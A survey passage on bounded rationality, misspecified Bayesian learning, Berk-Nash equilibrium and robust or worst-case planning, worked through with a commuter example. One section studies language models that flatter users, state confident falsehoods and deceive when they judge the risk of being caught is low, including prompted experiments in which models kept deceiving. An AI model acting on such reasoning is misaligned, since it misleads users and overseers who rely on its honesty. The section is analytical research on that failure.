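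However, Ortega and Stocker estimated a separate utility for each answer to each puzzle from participants' choices, instead of using the real payoffs. This makes a good fit easier to get. Their control puzzle, on which nobody had trained, also had one right answer, but its estimated utilities were comparatively flat. Participants presumably wanted to solve it as much as the others but had not learned how. The model therefore represents their difficulty in computing the answer as near-indifference between right and wrong answers.

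### Costs that fit better

To explain why similar states are harder to tell apart, the economists Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford proposed a neighbourhood-based cost. The modeller divides the states into overlapping neighbourhoods Xᵢ, and the agent pays for what it learns within each one:

C = Σ κᵢ P(Xᵢ) × (expected fall in entropy within Xᵢ).

In Dean and Neligh's version, one neighbourhood contains every possible number of red balls, and each pair of adjacent numbers forms its own neighbourhood. If a person's chance of answering "more than 50" jumps from 0 to 1 between 50 and 51 balls, the whole change falls within one pair, and the cost for that pair is high. If the chance rises gradually over ten pairs, the total cost is much lower. For small changes, the cost within a pair grows with the square of the change, so ten steps a tenth as large have roughly a tenth of the cost of one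 large step. The agent therefore accepts more mistakes near the threshold, as people did.

The neighbourhood cost does not fix the slow response to incentives, since with only two states it reduces to Shannon's cost. To fix this, Dean and Neligh tried either raising mutual information to a power or replacing Shannon's entropy with a more flexible formula. They compared the models on the second and fourth experiments together, using a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Shannon's cost scored 1,689 and the neighbourhood cost alone scored 1,690. Adding the power brought the score to 670, and adding the flexible entropy brought it to 647.

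The improvement is large, but the new parameters do not look like fixed properties of the human mind. The best power was 4.2 for the second experiment and 0.9 for the fourth, although the reward never varied in the fourth, so it provides little evidence about the power. Individuals also differed. In the second experiment, 29% of participants were best described as having learned nothing.

Most information costs that economists use are posterior-separable, meaning that the cost is the average of some function of the beliefs the agent might end up with. Both Shannon's cost and the neighbourhood cost have this form. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (De Oliveira and Mensch, 2026) shows how to test for smooth costs of this form using people's preferences between menus. One of its two conditions is that for every menu there is a single option that the agent values as much as the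 menu, and that would add nothing to the menu's value if it were included. There is already some evidence against the whole family. In the experiment with changing odds, the power model best described 43% of participants, more than any other model, and it was the only model tested that allowed learning without being posterior-separable.

All of these costs depend on what the agent learns, not on how. Someone who judges the colours at a glance makes many more mistakes at 51 balls than at 60, while someone who counts makes no more. The neighbourhood cost fits because most people glance, but it would be wrong for a person who counts, and the formula does not predict who will count and who will glance.

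### Limits on planning depth

An alternative is to model the procedure directly. A planner with depth d looks d steps ahead and then stops:

V_d(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V_{d−1}(s')],

where V₀ is whatever the agent assumes about everything beyond its horizon. Suppose two streets leave the commuter's home. The left one pays 1 at once and nothing afterwards. The right one pays nothing for two steps and 5 on the third. With V₀ = 0 and no discounting, a planner with depth 2 values the streets at 1 and 0 and always goes left. A planner with depth 3 always goes right. Softmax over the true values at β = 1 goes left only 2% of the time, and no positive β makes left more likely than right. A KL cost can produce the same mistake if the commuter has a strong habit of going left, but not because the reward is far away.

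Mehdi Keramati and colleagues (2016) studied planners that use habit for V₀, meaning that they simulate a few steps and then rely on values stored from experience. In a three-step task, the researchers found evidence that people plan this way and look less far ahead under time pressure. The model predicts that an agent will adjust immediately to a change within its horizon but keep using outdated values for anything beyond it. Under a KL cost, the agent's adjustment does not depend on how far ahead the change is.

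People may also stop planning ahead at particular points. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012), Quentin Huys and colleagues found that people planning a sequence of moves stopped evaluating a path as soon as they reached a large loss, even when this was a bad strategy. Suppose a road has a toll of 10 followed by a gain of 15. The road is worth 5, more than the tunnel's 2, but a planner who stops at the toll never counts the gain. The same planner would count the gain if it came first, whereas softmax over the true totals gives the same choice probabilities in either order.

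These models need more assumptions than a KL cost does. The modeller has to specify the depth, the values at the horizon and the rule for abandoning a path, and usually has to add softmax as well, because people do not make the same choice every time.

### Simplified representations

A planner can also save effort by leaving details out of its representation of the problem. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022) propose in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* that people choose which details to include by weighing the quality of the resulting plan against the complexity of the representation.

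Suppose roadworks lower the bridge's value today from 3 to 1, a pothole lowers the back road's from 0 to −1, and keeping either detail in mind costs 0.3. A commuter who ignores both takes the bridge and gets 1. One who represents only the roadworks takes the tunnel and gets 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. One who represents both also takes the tunnel but gets only 1.4. The commuter therefore does best to represent the roadworks and ignore the pothole. A KL cost on actions makes no prediction about which details the commuter will notice. Ho and colleagues tested what people notice by asking those who had planned routes through mazes which obstacles they had been aware of. People's awareness of an obstacle depended on how much it mattered to the plan.

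The theory depends on assumptions about what counts as one detail and how much effort each detail takes. It also does not explain how the mind finds a good simplification without first solving the full problem. The commuter cannot know that the pothole is irrelevant without some idea of which routes are worth considering.

### Resource-rational analysis

In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths place models like these in a general programme for discovering how people think. The researcher specifies the problem, the algorithms the mind could run and the computational resources each one uses, then predicts that people will use the algorithm that best balances expected utility against the resources used. The approach resembles bounded optimality, which is a standard for designing programs.

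One application is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting number. Suppose the commuter's first guess at today's travel time is 8 minutes too low. Each round of thought halves the error but takes effort that the commuter considers as bad as 0.75 minutes of error. The first three rounds remove 4, 2 and 1 minutes of error. A fourth would remove only half a minute, so the commuter stops with an estimate 1 minute too low. If each round took twice as much effort, the commuter would stop one round earlier, with an estimate 2 minutes too low. A KL cost with the first guess as its default would also pull the final estimate towards that guess. But the adjustment model also predicts that someone who interrupts the commuter after one round should hear an estimate 4 minutes too low. This extra prediction requires an assumption about what each round does.

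Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, defends assuming optimality as a way to gather evidence. Astronomers working with Newton's theory used discrepancies between predicted and observed orbits to find what they had left out. Similarly, a gap between people's behaviour and the best use of their assumed resources can point to a limit that the researcher missed. The researcher then adds that limit, derives new predictions and looks for the next gap.

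This works only if people use their resources nearly optimally, and the evidence is mixed. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer about a move with the disadvantage of having less time later. Strong players balanced the two, but weaker players spent too long on their moves. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) asked people what they would pay to make a task less demanding. They offered more when accuracy earned more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly understood their own attention costs, and experience and feedback did not necessarily remove the bias. A researcher who assumes optimality could mistake such misjudgments for a new kind of cost.

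### Latent inference budgets

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas, 2024) drops the assumption that people choose how much to compute. Its model runs a step-by-step algorithm, such as a search, and stops it after n steps. Each agent has its own n, and the researcher infers both n and the agent's goals from its behaviour.

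Suppose 40% of commuters look two steps ahead and 60% look three, so that 40% go left in the problem with two streets. Softmax with β of about 0.1 gives the same share, and so does a free-energy agent with β = 1 and a habit of going left 97% of the time. The table shows what each model predicts if the distant reward grows or moves closer.

| Share going left | Reward of 5 on step three | Reward of 9 on step three | Reward of 5 on step two |
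|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β ≈ 0.1 | 40% | 31% | 40% |
| KL cost, habit of going left | 40% | 1% | 40% |
| Budgets of two or three steps | 40% | 40% | 0% |

Jacob and colleagues tested the approach on inferring goals from routes, inferring what speakers meant from what they said, and predicting moves in human chess games. It matched or outperformed models that added softmax noise to good decisions. In chess, the inferred budgets were related to the players' skill.

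A budget of 100 steps is meaningful only for a particular search algorithm, so the modeller must also assume an algorithm. A strong player who examines a few well-chosen moves may search less than a weak player who examines many. If the modeller assumes the wrong algorithm, the strong player's better moves will look like the result of a larger budget.

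## How does an agent behave when its model is wrong and it does not know it?

Experience will correct an agent's wrong model only if the true process is among the hypotheses the agent considers, an assumption that learning theorists call realizability. If the assumption fails and the agent doesn't suspect it, the agent can keep making the same mistake even while it learns from new evidence and plans perfectly.

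### Why the true process may be missing

*Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on. One is the failure of realizability, the assumption that the agent's hypotheses include the true one. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of complete hypotheses about the world and shifts probability between them as evidence arrives. But an agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold even one hypothesis that is accurate in every detail. Such a hypothesis would also have to describe the agent itself, including the hypothesis.

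AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner, avoids this problem by considering every computable environment. This takes more computation than any of those environments does, and no computer could run AIXI. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well still assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among those it considers.

Predictions can also change what they predict. If a traffic app announces that the bridge will be clear, so many drivers may switch to it that it jams. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders look at the map and deliberately build something different, so whatever the map shows will be false.

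The argument from size has limits. According to the survey itself, a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, yet be unable to work out most of their consequences. An agent also doesn't need to describe the whole world to choose a route. If traffic jams occur independently with a fixed probability, a commuter who considers every probability from 0 to 1 has the true one among their hypotheses. So realizability can hold in a small, well-understood problem, but an agent in a large world can't count on it.

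One guarantee survives without realizability. A Bayesian agent's predictions are never much worse than those of any single hypothesis it considers. If the commuter gives a jam rate of 0.4 a prior probability of 1%, the total log loss of the commuter's forecasts will never exceed that hypothesis's loss by more than ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however many days pass. But the best hypothesis in the set may still be poor, and the guarantee covers forecasts, not actions. (Infra-Bayesianism, a later theory, aims at guarantees for actions too.)

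### Where beliefs settle

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that when every hypothesis a Bayesian considers is false, their beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence.

The economists Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch the reason for two hypotheses, θ₁ and θ₂. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and over many observations the average term approaches a difference between two KL divergences. After t observations,

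ln(odds of θ₂ to θ₁) ≈ ln(prior odds) + t × [K(θ₁) − K(θ₂)],

where K(θ) is the KL divergence of the true process from hypothesis θ.

Suppose the true chance of a jam is 0.6 and the commuter considers only two wrong values, 0.25 and 0.4. Their divergences from the true chance are 0.274 and 0.081 nats, so the odds in favour of 0.4 typically grow by about 21% a day. A commuter who starts 99 to 1 in favour of 0.25 will favour 0.4 by about 3 to 1 after 30 days and about 1,000 to 1 after 60.

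If two hypotheses fit equally well, beliefs may never settle. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 and the commuter considers only 0.4 and 0.6. Each jam multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5 and each clear day divides them by 1.5, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 100 days the commuter might well favour one of the wrong rates by 58 to 1, and eventually the odds will swing to the other.

### A commuter who rules out the truth

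Now suppose the true jam rate is 0.6, but the commuter considers only rates from 0 to 0.4, perhaps because traffic was never worse than that in the past. Within this range, higher rates fit the data better, so the estimate climbs toward 0.4. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is about 0.39 after 100 days with 60 jams, and 0.399 after 1,000 days with 600.

At a jam rate of 0.4, the bridge is worth 2.4, more than the tunnel's 2. The commuter therefore always takes the bridge and earns 1.6 a day instead of 2. More data only makes the commuter more certain of 0.4. If the true rate rose to 0.9, the belief would stay at 0.4 and the commuter would still take the bridge, earning 0.4 a day.

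The commuter has evidence that something is wrong. If the rate were 0.4, the chance of 60 or more jams in 100 days would be about 4 in 100,000. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, so the commuter's confidence in the best one doesn't fall when all of them fit badly. A commuter who also tested the best hypothesis against the data would begin to distrust the whole model, and would need a different way to plan.

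However, the commuter doesn't need a correct model to choose well. If the limit were 0.55 instead of 0.4, the best-fitting jam rate would be 0.55, the bridge would look worth 1.8, and the commuter would take the tunnel. The model would still be misspecified, but it would allow a jam rate above 0.5, the rate at which the two routes are equally good.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Berk's theorem takes the data as given, whereas an agent's actions affect what data it sees. The hypothesis that fits best can therefore depend on the agent's policy, and the policy depends on which hypothesis the agent believes. Esponda and Pouzo look for combinations of the two that can last. Let Q(·|a) be the true distribution of outcomes after action a, and Q_θ(·|a) the distribution under hypothesis θ. The misfit of θ under policy π is

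K(π, θ) = Σ π(a) KL(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a)).

A policy π is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that puts all its probability on hypotheses θ that minimise K(π, θ). In a game with several players, the same must hold for each player. Because K weights the errors for each action by π(a), a hypothesis can be badly wrong about actions the agent never takes and still be a best fit.

For the commuter with the 0.4 limit, always taking the bridge is an equilibrium. Always taking the tunnel is not, because a commuter who never used the bridge and heard nothing about it could hold any belief between 0 and 0.4, and would prefer the bridge under all of them.

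A Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs, not just the best available ones. Esponda and Pouzo show that the two concepts coincide if the true process is among the agent's hypotheses and the hypotheses that fit the data best all make the same predictions about every action, including untried ones. If the truth is among the hypotheses but some actions remain untried, the agent can keep a false belief about those actions. Suppose a commuter considers all jam rates possible but starts out convinced that the rate is about 0.7, when it is really 0.25. This commuter takes the tunnel, never learns the bridge's true jam rate, and loses 1 point a day. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, and enough trips over the bridge would end it. Such trips don't correct the beliefs of the commuter with the 0.4 limit, who already crosses the bridge every day.

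Every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has a Berk-Nash equilibrium under mild conditions, although the agent may have to randomise. The main condition rules out agents whose hypotheses all give zero probability to something that actually happens. To connect the equilibrium to learning, Esponda and Pouzo assume that agents play the same game repeatedly, update by Bayes' rule, and receive small random shocks to their payoffs, much like the noise in a random utility model. Under these assumptions, if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will settle down.

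With Yuichi Yamamoto, they later studied long-run behaviour more generally in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019). The equilibrium in that paper is looser than Berk-Nash, since different actions may rest on different beliefs and need not maximize today's payoff. For an agent that cares only about today's payoff, the two equilibria are the same whenever all the best-fitting hypotheses agree about the actions the agent actually takes.

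### The same taxes, two wrong models

The harm a wrong model does depends on which quantity it gets wrong. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a worker who misunderstands a progressive tax. Suppose effort x earns an income of x plus normally distributed luck, the tax on income z is z²/10, and the disutility of effort is equivalent to losing x²/10. The marginal tax rate at effort x averages x/5, so the best effort equates the after-tax return to a little more effort, 1 − x/5, with its added disutility, x/5, which gives x = 2.5.

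One worker believes that tax is a fixed amount plus a constant rate on all income. The best-fitting constant rate equals the average marginal rate at the worker's own level of effort, so this worker also chooses an effort of 2.5 and loses nothing. A second worker believes that tax is a fixed share of income. This worker learns the average rate, x/10, mistakes it for the marginal rate, and chooses an effort of 3.33. Both models are false, but the first gives the correct marginal rate, which is the only feature of the tax that matters for choosing effort.

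### Actions that undermine their own justification

An agent's data can also lead it to abandon whatever action it is taking. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high price. The monopolist believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside those ranges.

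If the monopolist always charges the low price of 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3, which predicts sales at that price exactly. It also predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100, so the monopolist raises the price. After a long run at the high price, the best-fitting hypotheses all predict sales of at least 26.8 at the low price, for revenue of at least 53.6, so the monopolist lowers it again. Esponda and Pouzo credit Yaw Nyarko with showing in 1991 that no single price can be a steady state in a special case of this problem.

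In the only equilibrium, the monopolist mixes between the two prices, charging the low one 35 times out of 36. The best fit is then a = 40 and b = 10/3, and both prices appear to bring in 66.7 on average. If the monopolist charged the high price more often than this, the best fit would make the low price look better, and if it charged the high price less often, the best fit would make the high price look better.

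The monopolist's actual average revenue under this mixture is also 66.7, so it earns what it expects, even though it predicts more than three times the true sales at the high price. Always charging the low price would bring in 68.

### Learning that makes things worse

Esponda and Pouzo also model Tversky and Kahneman's story of an instructor who concludes that criticism works and praise backfires. Each of a student's performances is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, so feedback has no effect. The instructor believes that the next performance will equal the last one plus an effect of the feedback. Poor performances are usually followed by better ones and good performances by worse ones because extreme draws are rare, but the instructor attributes these changes to criticism and praise.

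The instructor wants good performances but is penalised for criticising an above-average performance or praising a below-average one. If the penalty is 2 points for each point of difference from the average, the instructor ends up criticising every performance below 0.88, which is 81% of them. Performance then improves by an average of 0.33 after criticism and declines by an average of 1.43 after praise, which seems to confirm the instructor's view. An instructor who understood chance would criticise only the half that were below average. As the penalty approaches zero, the misinformed instructor comes to criticise every performance.

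Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack studied a related trap for overconfident people in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018). For example, a team leader's results might equal the leader's skill plus the team's quality, minus half the gap between the amount of work delegated and the team's quality. Skill and quality are both 5. The leader is right about the team's quality at first, but is certain of having a skill of 6.

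The leader delegates 5, expects a result of 11 and gets 10. The leader does not doubt their own skill, so they conclude that the team is worse than it seemed and revise their estimate of it to 4.3, which fits the result. They then delegate 4.3, which lowers the average result to 9.7, and they cut the estimate to 3.9. The process ends with an estimate of 3 and a result of 9, which is what the leader now expects. If the leader had ignored the evidence and kept delegating 5, the average result would have stayed at 10.

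Underconfidence does less damage here because the leader's adjustments shrink the gap between expected and actual results instead of widening it, as the overconfident leader's do. A leader who is certain of having a skill of 4 at first gets better results than expected and raises the estimate of the team. The leader then delegates too much, which lowers results and limits how far the estimate can rise. The estimate stops at 5.67, with a result of 9.67.

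### Problems with many steps

*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) extends the equilibrium to problems in which the agent's actions change its situation. The agent knows its rewards but has a set of hypotheses about the transition probabilities. Its policy and the true transitions determine how often, in the long run, it is in each state and takes each action there. The best-fitting hypotheses minimise the KL divergence weighted by those frequencies. In equilibrium, the policy is optimal for the MDP that the agent believes it is in. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) explains that if the true transitions are among the hypotheses and the agent's beliefs settle on them, the result is the ordinary long-run solution of the MDP.

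For example, the commuter may think that jams are independent when they actually come in runs. Suppose a jam follows a clear day with probability 0.1 and a jammed day with probability 0.7, and the commuter always knows whether yesterday was jammed. A quarter of all days are jammed, so the best-fitting independent model has a jam rate of 0.25. Under that model the bridge is worth 3, so the commuter takes it every day and does earn 3 on average. But after a jam the bridge is worth only 1.2. A commuter who understood the runs would take the tunnel on those days and average 3.2 over all days.

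Here the policy doesn't affect the belief. In two of the paper's own examples, the data the agent learns from are skewed. A worker doesn't realise that people are more likely to lose their jobs when new ones are hard to find, and so becomes too pessimistic about finding another job and accepts wages that are too low. An investor doesn't realise that shocks to their own preferences are correlated with shocks to productivity. The investor therefore invests more when productivity is low, underestimates productivity as a result, and invests too little overall.

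Esponda and Pouzo's equilibrium treats the agent's belief as fixed, but a patient agent may choose its actions partly to learn from them. An agent that repeatedly faces a one-step problem never expects extra information to hurt. Esponda and Pouzo show that an agent in an MDP can expect extra information to hurt, so an action that is optimal for a fixed belief might not be optimal for an agent that expects to keep learning. Their equilibrium is therefore a sound description of long-run behaviour if the agent is impatient enough or thinks it has nothing left to learn.

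### Language models

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models that flatter users, state falsehoods confidently or deceive. They prove theorems about an idealised learner and then run experiments on real models.

In the first theorem, a user makes a false claim and the learner either agrees with it or corrects it. A rater then approves of the response or doesn't. The learner assumes that if agreeing gets approval with probability θ, correcting gets approval with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a rater who usually approves of both. If it agrees a fraction π of the time, and the true approval rates are p for agreeing and q for correcting, the best-fitting θ is πp + (1 − π)(1 − q). The learner agrees if this value is above 0.5. The table gives an example of each main case.

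| True approval rate: agreeing, correcting | Best-fitting θ if it always agrees | Best-fitting θ if it always corrects | Long-run behaviour | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Agrees | Agree |
| 0.3, 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Corrects | Correct |
| 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Can settle on either | Correct |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Neither response is stable | Correct |

In the third case, a learner always agrees, and raters approve 60% of the time. It infers that they would approve of corrections only 40% of the time, although the true figure is 90%. Rewarding honesty more than flattery is therefore not enough to make this learner honest. To guarantee honesty, raters have to approve of corrections more than half the time and of flattery less than half the time.

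Xu and colleagues say the fourth case has no equilibrium, but their definition covers only learners that always give the same response. Esponda and Pouzo's existence theorem implies a mixed equilibrium, in which the learner agrees a quarter of the time. The result on confident falsehoods is the same theorem with the responses relabelled.

These theorems show what follows if a learner ties the two approval rates together. They give no evidence that language models do this, so the abstract's term for the failures, "structural necessities", is too strong. A learner that estimated the two rates separately, and tried both responses often enough, would correct the user in the last two cases.

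The theorem about deception has the same structure as the commuter's problem. Deception has a payoff of 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is caught, while honesty always has a payoff of 10, so deception is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below 0.45. A learner that considers only risks below 0.45 always deceives, whatever the true risk, and one that considers only risks above 0.45 is always honest. A learner that considers risks both above and below 0.45 can stay honest, but only while it believes the risk is high, and it gathers no evidence about the risk while it is honest.

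Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems that cannot represent the optimistic beliefs that would justify deception. But the believed risk below which deception is worthwhile depends on the payoffs, so a developer would need to know them in advance. If successful deception had a payoff of 1,000 instead of 100, this threshold would be 0.9, and a system that could only hold risk estimates above 0.6 might still deceive.

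The experiments used six language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT series. Each model played 50 rounds with fixed weights, and its prompt listed the actions and rewards from the last ten. In the flattery game, models mostly corrected the user when only corrections were well rewarded, and mostly agreed when only agreement was. They switched between correcting and agreeing most often when both rewards were rare, and results varied more from run to run when both were common.

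This resembles the theorem's predictions, but a much simpler rule could produce similar switching. An agent that repeats a choice after a reward and changes it after a failure would also switch most often when rewards are rare. Xu and colleagues measured the models' choices but not their beliefs about the rewards, so the results don't show that the models had the misspecified belief in the theorem.

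In the deception game, the researchers wrote the beliefs into the prompt. They told the overconfident agent that the risk of being caught was under 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". It went on deceiving nearly all the time, even when it was certain to be caught. They told the pessimistic agent that the risk was above 90%, and it almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. But they also told it that safety was its highest priority, which changed its goal as well as its belief.

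A third prompt told the agent to estimate the risk from experience and keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. These agents deceived less as the true risk rose, but often kept deceiving after it passed 45%. The short record may be part of the reason, since after ten honest rounds in a row the prompt no longer contained any example of being caught. The experiment shows that a prompt can keep a model's behaviour fixed against 50 rounds of contrary evidence. These experiments did not test whether training gives models beliefs that are as resistant to evidence.

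## How can an agent plan when it distrusts its model?

A commuter who has little data, or whose model fits the data badly, may suspect that the chance of a jam is not 0.25 but have no better estimate. One way to plan is to list the probabilities that seem possible and choose the route with the best worst case across that list.

### The worst case over a set

Suppose the commuter thinks the chance of a jam could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6. The bridge is then worth between 1.6 and 3.6 on average, while the tunnel is always worth 2. If the commuter chooses the route with the higher worst-case average, they take the tunnel, because the bridge's average could be as low as 1.6. If the range is 0.1 to 0.4 instead, the bridge's lowest average is 2.4, so they take the bridge.

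Only the highest figure in the set affects the choice. Lowering the bottom figure from 0.1 to 0 changes nothing, and neither does evidence that the low figures are much more likely, as long as the highest one stays in the set. The choice therefore depends heavily on which figures the commuter includes.

Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it an axiomatic basis in 1989. Much of its appeal comes from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) describes the experiment, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

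No single probability distribution can explain both preferences. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and adding yellow to both bets cannot reverse that. Maxmin explains both preferences because, in the worst case, the chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, but 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Formenti argues that these preferences are also reasonable, at least when the stakes are high.

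### Planning many steps against the worst case

In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published ways to apply the worst-case rule to MDPs. The agent has a set of possible transition probabilities, P(s,a), for each action in each state, and it solves

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + γ min Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s')],

where the minimum runs over the probabilities in P(s,a). This recursion assumes that the set is rectangular, which means that the probabilities for one state and action can take any value in their range regardless of the values elsewhere. Mai and Jaillet explain why this helps. The worst case for a whole policy splits into a separate small problem for each state and action, and the answer to each problem does not depend on how often the policy takes that action. With a discount factor below 1, each round of the recursion also shrinks the remaining error by a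 fixed proportion, so planning takes only modestly more work than in an ordinary MDP.

Without rectangularity, the small problems become one large one. Suppose a delivery driver uses 30 crossings, each in good or bad condition. The driver can consider each crossing separately if their conditions are unrelated. But if the conditions are linked, the driver may have to search through over a billion combinations to find the worst one that could actually happen.

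*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that when shared factors drive the transition probabilities, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, and this holds even with a single factor. No one knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem. The proof shows that a fast method for finding the worst case would also solve a well-known hard problem, finding a large group of members in a network who are all connected to one another. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding a policy that is only nearly optimal can also be NP-hard, even if the transition probabilities are rectangular and only the costs are linked.

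One exception is a useful class of linked sets in which a norm limits the overall size of the errors in the transition probabilities. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an efficient way to evaluate policies for this class.

### How rectangular sets exaggerate the danger

An agent can make any set rectangular by ignoring the links between its parts, but this adds scenarios that the agent knows are impossible. Suppose the commuter crosses the river every morning and evening. Roadworks raise the bridge's jam chance to 0.6 at one of these times and leave it at 0.1 at the other, but the commuter doesn't know which. Taking the bridge both ways yields 1.6 + 3.6 = 5.2 in either case, while taking the tunnel both ways yields 4. A rectangular set also includes the impossible case where the jam chance is 0.6 at both times, so the bridge seems to guarantee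 only 3.2. The commuter therefore takes the tunnel both ways and gets 1.2 a day less than the bridge would yield.

The exaggeration grows with the number of estimates. Suppose a planner estimates ten jam chances from separate data, each with a 95% confidence interval. The chance that all ten true values lie above the tops of their intervals is about 1 in 10¹⁶, yet the rectangular worst case puts all ten at the top.

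A looser condition, s-rectangularity, lets the agent link its uncertainty about the actions available in the same state. Suppose the city has two bridges, each worth 4 if clear and 0 if jammed. One has roadworks and a 0.6 chance of a jam, while the other has a 0.1 chance, but the commuter doesn't know which is which. If the commuter treats the bridges separately, each guarantees only 1.6 on average, so the commuter takes the tunnel. But a commuter who knows that only one bridge has roadworks can flip a coin between them and get 2.6 on average wherever the roadworks are. Randomising therefore protects against uncertainty here, whereas in the softmax model it was a mistake. Mai and Jaillet show that planning with s-rectangular sets is still tractable if they are convex, although the worst case in each state now depends on the policy and is harder to compute.

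If the roadworks stay in one place, the commuter can do better still by counting the jams on each bridge and settling on the one with fewer. Over a long period, this earns nearly 3.6 a day. An s-rectangular planner assumes that the roadworks might move every morning, so it doesn't use the count. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* includes a small example in which policies that change over time strictly outperform those that do not.

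### A penalised worst case

An agent that plans with a set of models treats those in the set as fully credible and all others as impossible. If the commuter's range for the chance of a jam stops at 0.4, a chance of 0.40 can decide the route, while 0.41 is ignored. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a more gradual rule. In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (2001), they start from an economy in which people and policymakers recognise that their models are approximations.

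The agent keeps a reference model q but imagines that the truth could be any other distribution p. It counts distant alternatives less, by adding a penalty proportional to their KL divergence from q:

V = min { E_p[u] + (1/κ) KL(p‖q) } = −(1/κ) ln E_q[exp(−κu)],

where the minimum runs over all distributions p. The distrust parameter κ sets how seriously the agent takes alternatives to its model. (Hansen and Sargent use its inverse, θ.) The worst case, p\*, is proportional to q exp(−κu), so it shifts probability towards bad outcomes. The derivation is the same as for the Gibbs rule, with the sign of the utility reversed. KL control was too optimistic about traffic, whereas this rule is deliberately pessimistic.

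The table applies the rule to the bridge, with 0.25 as the reference jam chance.

| κ | Worst-case jam chance | Average payoff at that chance | Penalty | Value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.25 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 0.17 | 2.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 1.90 | 0.58 | 2.48 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 1.12 | 1.33 |

At κ = 1 the worst-case jam chance is 0.95, which would give the bridge an average payoff of only 0.21. Because that chance is so far from 0.25, the penalty adds back 1.12, bringing the bridge's value to 1.33. The tunnel's payoff is 2 regardless of traffic, so its value does not depend on κ. The commuter switches to the tunnel when κ passes (ln 3)/2, or about 0.55.

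Switching to the tunnel loses 1 per trip if the original model was right and gains 0.4 if the true jam chance is 0.6. If these were the only two possibilities, switching would be better on average only if the commuter thought the 0.6 figure was more than 71% likely to be right. A commuter who could state that probability would not need a worst-case rule, and could use it to average the two jam chances.

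The effect of κ depends on the size of the stakes. Suppose κ is 0.1 and the commuter plans ten days ahead. If jams on different days are independent, ten trips over the bridge are worth 28.4, compared with 20 for the tunnel. But if the bridge will be either clear for all ten days or jammed for all ten, the trips become one large gamble between 40 and 0, worth 13.3, and the commuter takes the tunnel. Under maxmin with jam probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4, the bridge would be worth 24 in both cases.

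### What the axioms require

In 2006, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini showed that the set and the KL penalty are special cases of what they called variational preferences:

V = min { E_p[u] + c(p) }.

The function c is a penalty for considering distribution p, and it is zero for at least one distribution. Maxmin sets c to zero for distributions inside the set and infinity for those outside, while Hansen and Sargent's rule sets it to (1/κ) KL(p‖q).

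The axioms behind variational preferences allow for hedging, so a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. They also weaken the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already weakened it to certainty independence, under which mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, never changes which is better. The 2006 paper weakened it further, so that changing the sure payoff still cannot reverse the ranking of the mixtures, but changing its share can.

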